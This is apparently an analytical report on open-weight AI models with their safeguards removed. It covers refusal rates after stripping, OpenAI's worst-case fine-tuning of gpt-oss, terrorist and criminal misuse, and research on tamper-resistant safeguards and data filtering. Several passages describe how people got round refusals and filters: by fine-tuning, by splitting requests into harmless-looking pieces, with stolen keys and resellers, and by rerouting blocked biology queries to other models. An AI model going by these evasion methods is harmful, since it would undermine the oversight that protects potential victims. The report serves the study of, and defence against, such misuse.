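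In the same test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 without its safeguards, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026). The Turkish news agency's headline gives the three-in-five figure only for models with their safeguards removed, whereas CBS News gives it for all the models tested.

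This Llama model has 8 billion parameters, a typical size for the models in circulation with their safeguards removed. The fall in its refusals from 97 to 3 shows that someone can remove nearly all of a model's refusals, even when the developer has trained it well. These figures don't measure the quality of its answers. A small model from 2024 has much less knowledge than the best current ones and probably makes more mistakes.

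### What the incident tracker counts

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker contains more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools. The published totals do not separate models with their safeguards removed from hosted products, so they cannot show how many of the attackers used a model with its safeguards removed.

At least one prominent case involved a hosted product, ChatGPT. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned group used it to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The public evidence for models with their safeguards removed is weaker, more like the unconfirmed boast that the Counter Extremism Project found in a pro-ISIS chat room.

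Linking more than 70 deaths to these cases also doesn't show that AI caused them. Some of the attackers might have found the same information elsewhere, or carried out the attack without it. To use the tracker to estimate uplift, someone would have to establish for each case what the attacker learned from the model and whether the attack depended on it. Hadley points out that the count lags behind events, because prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier.

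### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI made a deliberately harmful version and measured its abilities in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous others could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Developers had usually tested whether the version of an open-weight model they released refused harmful requests.

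The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could modify gpt-oss but not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, and with a little care the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology and on using a web browser.

The altered model was about as capable as o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time. It beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below the level it calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

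The model outscored human experts on long written answers about biological threats, but it remained worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. A novice working alone would particularly need help finding mistakes, because experiments often fail and a beginner may not know why.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

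OpenAI had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but one flaw in the study makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open-weight models than it was. OpenAI did not give those models the same harmful training, so their true worst cases were probably closer to that of gpt-oss, or above it. Other limitations make gpt-oss look less dangerous. The training dataset was fairly small and the software tools were simple, and an attacker might have gained more by restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

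Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, neither of which requires the million-dollar budget the study assumes. This makes the study's results more relevant to ordinary stripped models than they would otherwise be, though few of those models are as large as gpt-oss-120b, and cheap stripping methods can damage a model more than the study's method.

The study also relied mainly on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and nobody used the model in a laboratory. It is good evidence that gpt-oss was not far ahead of other models in tests, but much weaker evidence about how many novices could have built a weapon with any of them.

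### How small increases add up

Comparing each release only with the models already online has the weakness that Bengio and colleagues pointed out, that small increases add up.

In the invented example above, the new model raised the number of successful novices from 28 to 30 out of 100. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than three. Ten further releases that each add two would all be permitted, and the number would reach 50, five times as many as with web search. A rule that compared every release with the original 28 would block the first of those ten, because it would raise the number to 32, four more than 28.

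For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds.

An absolute limit is harder to apply once someone has broken it. If a model above the limit is already online, a second developer can truthfully argue that withholding an equally capable model would achieve little. The limit therefore mainly restrains whoever would cross it first, and each developer has a commercial reason to let a competitor go first. But without an absolute limit, nobody has to consider whether the level they are all approaching is acceptable.

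### Biology and newer models

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now old. In July 2025, the company was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. If open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by less than a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, the best of them had probably matched ChatGPT Agent's general abilities by mid-2026. Their abilities in biology could be further ahead or behind.

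*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 study by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey for the research organisation RAND. They found that models of the time could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. This weakens the argument that models only repeat scattered facts, but it doesn't show how often a novice who followed the guidance would succeed, or how much better the novice would do than with a search engine or an older model.

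There is less evidence about what the newest open-weight models can do without their safeguards. In mid-2025, OpenAI published an attempt to remove the safeguards from its own gpt-oss. Hadley wrote a year later that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such an attempt. His concern still applies to Kimi K3, a much larger model whose behaviour without safeguards was unknown outside Moonshot when he wrote.

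It would help to repeat OpenAI's experiment on current open-weight models, giving every model the same harmful training. A trial with novices could then test whether the altered models' higher scores lead to more successful laboratory work. Rising benchmark scores would be much less alarming if novices did no better with the altered models, but a large increase in novices' success would matter even if each new model was only slightly better than the last.

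### Do terrorists gain anything new?

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that the danger is often overstated. They accept that AI helps terrorists produce propaganda and research targets faster and more cheaply, but they find little evidence that it gives terrorists substantially new abilities. They say chemical, biological and radiological weapons would still require a great deal of skill and knowledge, and they think the difficulty of making and deploying these weapons largely explains why terrorists have rarely used them.

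Al-Qaeda invested significantly in chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s. It may have developed workable chemical devices, but it has never demonstrated a serious operational capability. This is good evidence that money and determination are not enough to build one. It is less clear whether a capable AI model would have changed the outcome. A model might have supplied missing knowledge, but not materials or practical skill.

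Glazzard and colleagues also point to earlier alarms, such as President Obama's 2009 warning of terrorist cyberattacks. Nobody has since confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists instead turned to knives and vehicles, and publicised their attacks on social media. Past false alarms are a reason to be cautious about new warnings, but a new technology could still be different.

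Other researchers share some of this scepticism. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise the tendency to portray violent extremists as quick and skilled adopters of every new technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by individuals and online propaganda, more than it will create new forms of terrorism. It also predicts that AI will strengthen governments' counterterrorism work.

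Hadley agrees with nearly all of Glazzard and colleagues' reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion about models stripped of their safeguards. He considers them the kind of cheap, simple tool that terrorists prefer. Glazzard and colleagues suggest that fear of surveillance may be one reason terrorists have made limited use of AI. Hadley's reply is persuasive on this point because a model that runs offline removes much of that fear.

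The models without safeguards that are cheap to run at home are mostly small, and their answers are less reliable. A terrorist who wants the best available knowledge therefore has to give up some of the simplicity or privacy that makes a model without safeguards attractive.

The likelihood that terrorists will use a model does not show that it will help them overcome the difficulties of making a weapon. Hadley argues that a model could help without providing a single decisive set of instructions. Over a long conversation, it could correct small mistakes, help choose a target and encourage someone who was hesitating. This is plausible for a lone attacker with a simple weapon, and tests made up of single questions would miss it. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because encouragement cannot replace laboratory skill.

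Hadley worries most about individuals who radicalise themselves. He also complains that speculative catastrophes take attention and money from harms that are already happening, and Glazzard and colleagues make a similar complaint about hypothetical terrorist catastrophes. They differ more on whether AI already helps terrorists enough in practice to deserve a large share of that attention.

Newer evidence suggests that organised groups have adopted AI faster than the sceptics thought. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in summer 2025 and early 2026. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier, and Juelich describes the group using it in combat as well as daily operations. This counts against the idea that terrorists use AI for little besides propaganda. But using AI to fight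 more effectively doesn't necessarily bring a group closer to a chemical or biological weapon, so the interviews are compatible with the view that AI mainly makes existing activities more efficient.

Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Falsifiable predictions are useful in this debate because both sides can explain the absence of an attack, one by saying the obstacles are high and the other by saying an attack is a matter of time. But these predictions are about how the first attack will happen, so they will be hard to check unless there is one.

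## How the threat differs from misuse of hosted products

A company that hosts a model can refuse harmful requests and close the accounts behind them, but nobody can use these measures against an attacker who runs a model on private hardware. Hosting companies often notice misuse late, though. In 2026, Anthropic found attackers who had already used its Claude models for weeks, some of them through stolen access, and taken their victims' data.

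### Who can act at each stage

| Stage | Hosted product | Open-weight model at an inference provider | Open-weight model on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | The developer can check identity, payment and country | The provider can make the same checks | Anyone can download the weights |
| Asking | The model may refuse, and filters can block the request | The model may refuse, and the provider can add filters | The model may refuse until the user strips it |
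| Receiving the answer | Filters can stop the answer | The provider's filters can stop the answer | Nobody else can intervene |
| Repeating over weeks | The developer can spot a pattern if it keeps records | The provider can spot a pattern if it keeps records | Only the user has a record |
| Being discovered | The developer, victims or investigators may notice | The provider, victims or investigators may notice | Victims or investigators may notice |
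| Being stopped | The developer can ban the user, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model | The provider can ban the user, who can take the same model elsewhere | Police can seize the hardware, but nobody can recall the weights |

The table shows what each party can do, which is often more than it actually does. The best evidence of what parties do in practice comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. If an account shows signs of resale, or of use from a country Anthropic does not serve, the company can demand proof of identity and ban users who don't provide it. Inference providers could do the same, but little public evidence shows how many do.

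Refusals work best against openly malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. The same tactic could work on an open-weight model hosted by an inference provider, but someone running a model with its safeguards removed on their own hardware doesn't need it.

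A company that hosts its models can limit the quality of the help a user gets, even before it notices that user. Anthropic's filters blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so a researcher working on bird flu spent several weeks using two of its weakest models, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help. On private hardware, the only such limit is the ability of the best model the user can run.

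A provider's records help it recognise misuse because single requests often look innocent. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are ordinary office work, but also had it write briefings that described the purpose as evading European trade controls. Records also make outside tips more useful. After people investigating the Wagner mercenary group contacted Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, the company could look for the account behind it.

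Some hosted services agree to store none of their customers' content, so not all hosted use leaves a record of the requests. One platform for biologists used such a service to hide its requests. Anthropic requires content to be kept for 30 days for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

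The developer of an open-weight model can do very little once someone misuses it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that developers cannot monitor how people use published weights or trace misuse to its source, and that a repaired version helps only if downstream developers adopt it. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.ai has a commercial reason to play the problem down, which makes the admission more convincing.

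### What Anthropic stopped, and when

Some of the most damaging attacks in Anthropic's report came from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached the data of about 200 customers of another company, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

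Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its detection, and contacted government authorities, other companies and victims. It could warn victims because the attackers' requests showed whom they were attacking. If the attackers had used a private model, nobody could have learned this from the requests. Anthropic's warnings still came too late to prevent many of the thefts, and the attackers had used one stolen key for about three weeks.

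A ban can also move the misuse elsewhere. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing research that would make a virus more transmissible. Staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The company does not accuse the scientists of intending harm. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays that disguised the users' locations, and told governments and other AI companies.

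The operator returned within days. Anthropic then saw the platform's developer change the software to send biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. Before each new version went live, an automatic test checked that requests Claude would refuse no longer reached it. The filter had worked, but the researchers probably still got help from another model. Anthropic does not identify the other models as open-weight, though an open-weight model would suit this purpose well.

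Hosted models can also support a very large operation before anyone stops it. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 people through more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

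Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how much misuse there was, what share of it the company caught, or whether hosted products are misused more often than private models.

A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude, a hosted model, to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the development. But the ban did not affect the finished system, which used language models running on the agency's own machines. Attackers could similarly build hacking tools with a strong hosted model and then run them on a weaker private one.

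### Stolen and resold access

An attacker with a stolen API key looks like a legitimate customer. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

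A stolen API key hides a user's identity much better than it hides their requests, which still go to Anthropic, where the model can refuse them and staff may eventually notice a pattern. Someone privately running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed faces neither obstacle, so even a hosted product with badly weakened safeguards offers some control that published weights do not.

Resellers weaken account checks in a similar way. They buy or steal access, then pass on requests from people the AI company never sees. One relay exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning a reseller cuts off all of its customers at once, but large operations keep spare accounts. Operators linked to Alibaba, who wanted Claude's answers as training data, lost a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly switched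 to another pool. Attackers can buy access from the same kinds of network.

Buyers take a risk too. One group that offered discounted access to Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

### The cost of running a large model privately

*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (Saxe, June 2026) estimates that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200s, Nvidia data-centre chips with about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. Kimi K3 would not fit, since it takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

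Cheaper machines are limited to weaker models. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes a test of models on 64 real coding tasks. A leading hosted model solved 40 of them, while a model that fits on a single graphics processor solved about a third. The largest open-weight model in the test matched the hosted one but needed eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Compression can reduce the memory a model needs. freeCodeCamp (2026) reports that a heavily compressed GLM-5 takes up 241 gigabytes, just small enough for a Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory.

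According to the same article, two inference providers charge $0.80 and $1.00 per million input tokens for GLM-5. Vapor Panda's agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one break-in, which would cost between $1,120 and $1,400 at those prices. Few attackers would buy a server to avoid that expense, so those who do probably want privacy.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This is reasonable, but that group includes successful criminals as well as states. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. Someone who collected such a ransom could afford a lot of hardware.

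The barrier also falls over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, and the imec result suggests the warning was justified. Still, writing scam messages doesn't require the best model, so the price of large servers does little to prevent that kind of misuse.

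Sending attackers to inference providers also doesn't help much unless the providers check what their customers do, which some policy proposals would require. Saxe expects criminals to set up underground inference providers, much as they already trade in malware and stolen passwords. They may not need to, because a start-up in Palo Alto openly sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Attackers can also rent a server and install the model on it. The cloud company then knows who is paying and can switch the machine off, but it would not ordinarily read the requests.

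### Why some attackers accept being watched

Saxe argued that many attackers had avoided AI agents for fear of leaving a record with an AI company, and that GLM-5.2 had removed this obstacle. The known cases give this only limited support. The four groups CrowdStrike examined mostly used Claude, before and after GLM-5.2 came out. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that another campaign used Claude Code and DeepSeek side by side against governments in Asia and financial companies on three continents. Fear of being watched did not stop these attackers, but attackers who were deterred, or who moved to private models, would be much harder to find.

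One reason for attackers to accept the risk of using hosted models is that hosted models are better. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking ability of open-weight models six to seven months behind that of hosted ones. Attackers value the newest models highly. The criminal who demanded the large ransom also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

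However, attackers rarely get help from the best hosted models. Apart from one campaign to collect training data, none of the misuse that Anthropic described involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strictest safeguards or the fewest users. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The gap that matters to them is between the best open-weight model and the best hosted model that will still help them, which is narrower than the usual figures suggest.

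The gap between open-weight and hosted models may already have closed for building exploits. GLM-5.3 did better than Opus 4.8 in the Japanese institute's tests, and Opus 4.8 was the most capable Claude model that CrowdStrike found in the four groups' systems. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who only needs help building exploits now has less reason to put up with a hosted company's monitoring. Hosted models probably still have an advantage in long attacks.

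### Detection, attribution and punishment

In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the attackers they catch. The companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use, so the authorities lose a source of information about hackers who switch to those models.

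One of Lee's examples is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents had used. Without knowing the model, investigators can't ask a company for its records or tell it to close an account.

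The records can reveal a lot about the people involved. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and found that a member was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Investigators would struggle to learn this from a victim's network.

Lee's argument applies to both DeepSeek's hosted service and private copies of its weights, but the two call for different responses. The hosted service receives its users' requests, so DeepSeek could report attackers if it chose to or if a government made it. When attackers run a private copy, no company receives their requests or has anything to report. Pressure on Chinese developers might therefore help with the hosted service but would do nothing about private copies.

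A hosted service's name doesn't always show which model is answering. Anthropic says that DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, especially those sent through coding tools such as Claude Code, and showed the customers Claude's answers. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 12 million exchanges in 14 days to DeepSeek's efforts to copy Claude's abilities. Some of the forwarded requests came from an IT worker handling data from a Russian defence agency. If this account is right, some attackers who seemed to be using DeepSeek may have been getting help from Claude, and Anthropic, an American company, may have had records of what they asked.

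Investigators also have evidence that doesn't depend on the model, because attackers with a private model still need servers, domains and a way to move stolen data, and they still make mistakes. Lee describes a contractor for Chinese intelligence and the Chinese military that built a scanning platform and a network for disguising traffic, long before AI agents could do such work. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind both. In the campaign that SC Media reported, researchers found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attack scripts and the operators' logs.

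But the contractor had been operating since May 2018, so catching such groups was slow even without AI. Punishing them is harder still when they work for a government that protects them, whatever model they use. Private models probably hinder early detection the most, because a company that hosts a model may see an attack while the attacker is still planning it. They hinder attribution less, and perhaps make very little difference to punishing state hackers.

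### Withdrawing a model

A government can quickly end all access to a hosted model, as the US did in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. On June 12 the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

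The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

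Most of the details come from Anthropic. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later confirmed that the controls had been relaxed.

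It is doubtful whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in this finding, but the finding is plausible because the flaws were minor and some were already known. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people using it for defence. Saxe objected that the government had shut down a closely monitored model while attackers could run GLM-5.2 unmonitored.

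No government could do the same to published weights. If the US government had issued such an order against Kimi K3 after Moonshot published the weights on July 27, it might have shut down Moonshot's own service in the United States and stopped American registries from offering the files. People who had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them.

Published weights also limit what a government can achieve by withdrawing a hosted model. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees with a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of hostile hands, noting that open-weight models are already very useful for many offensive tasks. That conclusion may be too strong for the most advanced abilities, since GLM-5.2 built no complete exploits in the July tests. But withdrawing a hosted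 model can keep its abilities from attackers only until someone publishes a model that matches it, as GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

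## Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can't recall weights once they are published, so researchers have tried to build in safeguards that survive later changes to the model. People can still undo every method tested so far, though some take much more work to undo than others. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of change, some hostile and some innocent. It counted a hostile change as a success only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. All 21 models ended up giving detailed harmful answers, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

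The models had at most 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

Most attempts to make safeguards last start with a finished model and train it so that its refusals will survive further training. Some researchers instead leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model can provide less of it if its safeguards are removed.

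### Training refusals to last

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, refusal training is often only a "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. In some tamper-resistant training methods, the developer therefore repeatedly alters the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the weights so that the same alteration achieves less. Other methods scramble the model's internal processing of harmful requests, so that it produces nothing useful even if it doesn't refuse.

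Hossain and colleagues scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. After the most effective tampering, the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 0.88. The best of the hardened versions scored 0.12 less, but the hardening had badly damaged it. Before any tampering, it got about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

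The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models. Two of the defences reduced Llama's knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, about the level of guessing, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. Four others made almost no difference on two of the three models.

These defences did better against weaker tampering. When the researchers tuned one defence carefully and allowed only a short period of further training on mostly harmless data, the score for one Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength tampering, scores with the tuned defences were still at least 0.82. This kind of training may therefore help a company that accidentally weakens refusals by fine-tuning a model on its own documents, but it offers little protection against someone who removes them deliberately.

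Inventors of such defences commonly report that they resist hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, using a small batch of examples. An inventor may test a defence against a few attacks with fixed settings, while a real attacker can keep changing the settings until something works.

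### Removing knowledge afterwards

A related approach, called unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. If it worked, a model stripped of its refusals would have little dangerous knowledge to reveal. But Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. According to Tse and colleagues, as few as ten can be enough, even if they are unrelated to the removed subject. A model could hardly relearn a field of science from ten unrelated examples, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

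*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a search for a method that developers could use to remove a dangerous ability after a safety test had found it. The method had to withstand hostile fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights, and leave useful related skills intact. The researchers used factual recall and running code as harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, and none of the methods they tried met all the requirements.

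Newer work instead aims to stop a released model from later learning a chosen ability. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a model can resist training in that ability while remaining useful for everything else. Such resistance would matter even for a model that never had the dangerous knowledge, since an attacker could otherwise train the model to acquire it.

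### Leaving material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), is the best-known test of filtering training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

The filter first searched every document for terms from a list. The strictest version discarded any document with at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept nearly half of them. This check took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model. It also reduced the main drawback of filtering, which is the loss of harmless documents that contain listed terms.

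To check for unintended damage, the researchers tested the models on 53 subjects outside the filtered area, on school and college biology, and on common-sense reasoning and reading, and found no noticeable loss. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of harmless questions about related biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

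The researchers then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific text. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied to finished models could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those methods but didn't restore any of the filtered knowledge.

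This is the strongest published result for any safeguard on open weights, but 10,000 steps is a small obstacle. The training took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to be a bigger obstacle, and note that their dataset and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker would probably spend less, because they wouldn't need to write the tests, but experts willing to assemble dangerous material would be harder to find than experts willing to make a harmless substitute.

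O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training text, expecting it to strengthen the filter, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Two follow-ups in 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a page about farming could lose a sentence about disease and keep the rest. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents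 had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

Filtering also seems compatible with refusal training, even though removing a subject from the training data might be expected to make it harder for a model to recognise which questions to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

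Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The last column shows how much the model's error rose on questions about biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep.

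| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Added error on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Suppression made the model about 20 times harder to retrain than document filtering alone, and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than unlearning or token filtering. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from about three times at 113 million parameters. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data, and Glarou and Jaggi stress that retraining eventually undid every method. They did not test models anywhere near the size of the leading open-weight ones.

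Document filtering held up against 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but failed after 100,000 here, probably largely because the two studies measured different things. This study measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve with little training as the model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer specific questions, which is closer to what an attacker wants. Medicine is also a far broader subject than the one filtered in *Deep Ignorance*, and the models here were smaller. Neither figure shows how long a filter would last in a model a hundred times larger.

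Evidence about filtering in commercial models is also limited. Several large developers say they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters aimed at individual harms for the future. OpenAI removed some biology material from the training data of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite the company's own tests as evidence that this filtering was ineffective, so the filtering method may matter as much as the decision to filter.

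### Facts from outside

A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and models trained on filtered data answered them well when given the relevant summaries. Adding a defence that scrambles the processing of harmful material prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. Tse and colleagues see the same weakness in unlearning, since a capable model can regain removed knowledge from a prompt.

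O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems to, because an attacker who can find the right document and give it to the model may learn little more from the model than from reading the document. This argument is persuasive for a single fact on one page, but less so for a long project, in which a model might search through hundreds of papers, combine them and explain them to a novice.

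Filtering a model's training data might make it less useful to an attacker even if the attacker gives it a search engine. Human experts search for information in their own field better than other people do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, a filtered model would be worse at choosing what to look for and at noticing mistakes.

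### Skills that a useful model needs

Filtering works best on knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, such as specialist facts about dangerous viruses. It is less suited to hacking skills, which overlap with the ordinary programming that a useful model needs. Even if a developer filtered out descriptions of known attacks, a model that understands software might work out much of the missing material. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether models can do this and, more broadly, whether they can develop dangerous abilities from harmless text.

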